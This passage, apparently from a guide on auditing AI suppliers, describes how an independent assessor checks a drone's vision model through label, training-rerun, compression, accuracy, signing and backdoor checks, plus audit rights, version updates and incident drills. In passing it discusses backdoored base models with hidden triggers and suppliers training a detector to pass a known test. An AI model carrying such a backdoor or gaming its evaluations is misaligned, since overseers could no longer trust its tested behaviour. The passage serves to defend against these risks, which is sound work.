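Under CMMC, the company that wants a certificate hires and pays its outside assessor. Assessors who fail too many customers may lose business to more lenient ones.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and repeated some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show which one mattered most.

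Factory emissions are easier to measure than AI security, but the conflict of interest is the same. The drone manufacturer should therefore choose the assessor, even if the contractor pays part of the fee. Several buyers of the same model could share the cost and have a second assessor repeat a tenth of the checks.

### Assessing the drone's vision model

The manufacturer hires an assessor before it releases a new detector. The assessor tests each claim separately:

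| Claim | Evidence requested | Check made | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photographs have correct labels | All photographs, labels and labelling instructions | Independent annotators relabel 600 chosen at random | Small groups of wrong labels |
| The contractor used only these photographs and the named base model | Training record, code and committed checkpoints | Rerun the last few of 1,000 training segments and 100 random ones, and compare the delivered weights with the base | Tampering in segments not rerun, and how the developer trained the base model |
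| The integrator only compressed the checkpoint | Software version, settings and calibration measurements | Repeat the compression and compare hashes | Harmful behaviour that honest compression activates |
| The detector is accurate | The packaged file | Test it on 3,000 new photographs, with separate results for each class and type of weather | Behaviour when a trigger is present |
| Nobody can change a stored model alone | Permission lists and change log | Watch an attempt on the live system, and plant 20 faults | Other kinds of fault, and two insiders working together |
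| The drone rejects altered models | A spare drone | Change one byte of the model file, then try an old version | Misuse of the real signing key |
| The detector has no backdoor | Full-size and packaged weights | Run backdoor detectors suited to vision models | Most of the claim |

The assessor should report a result for each row, because an overall pass would hide the last row. If every check succeeds, the manufacturer has good evidence about accuracy, compression and the drone's file check, but still little about the base model. The manufacturer can accept this risk if the drone also has a distance sensor that reliably stops it near people.

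### Audit rights, updates and drills

The assessor can't insist on most of this access unless a contract grants it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* recommends including audit rights in contracts with AI suppliers. The clause should let the assessor choose records at random, rerun training and plant faults, and should set how long the supplier keeps its checkpoints. It also has to cover subcontractors. For example, the manufacturer buys its photographs from a data vendor and can't inspect the annotation firm unless the vendor's contract with that firm allows it.

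A government buyer can also enforce a supplier's written claims. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns that contractors who overstate a model's accuracy or misrepresent its training data can face false-claims lawsuits. It also advises contractors to set rules for new versions and retraining, so they can later show that an update did not change what they had promised.

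An assessment applies to one version. The joint guidance advises organisations to test each new version before approving it and to keep a register of approved ones. When the weights change, the manufacturer should repeat the accuracy and compression checks, and compare the old and new detectors on the same photographs. Average accuracy can stay the same even when many individual answers change. If the new version corrects 40 mistakes and makes 40 new ones, a person should look at all 80 photographs. The assessor should also replace some test photographs each time, because a supplier that learns what is in the test can train the detector to pass it.

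Incident drills test claims about what happens when the other controls fail. The assessor might tell the contractor that the base model has a backdoor, then time how long the contractor takes to identify the affected releases, warn the manufacturer and return every drone to a safe model. The assessor can compare these times with legal deadlines, such as the 24 hours that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act allows for an early warning.

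A drill can also reveal conflicts between controls that each work properly on their own. The drone's version counter rejects old software, so it may block the earlier, safe model. The manufacturer would then have to sign that model again under a higher version number, using a key that it keeps offline. The drill may show that only one employee can reach the key, which would delay the fix if that person were on holiday.
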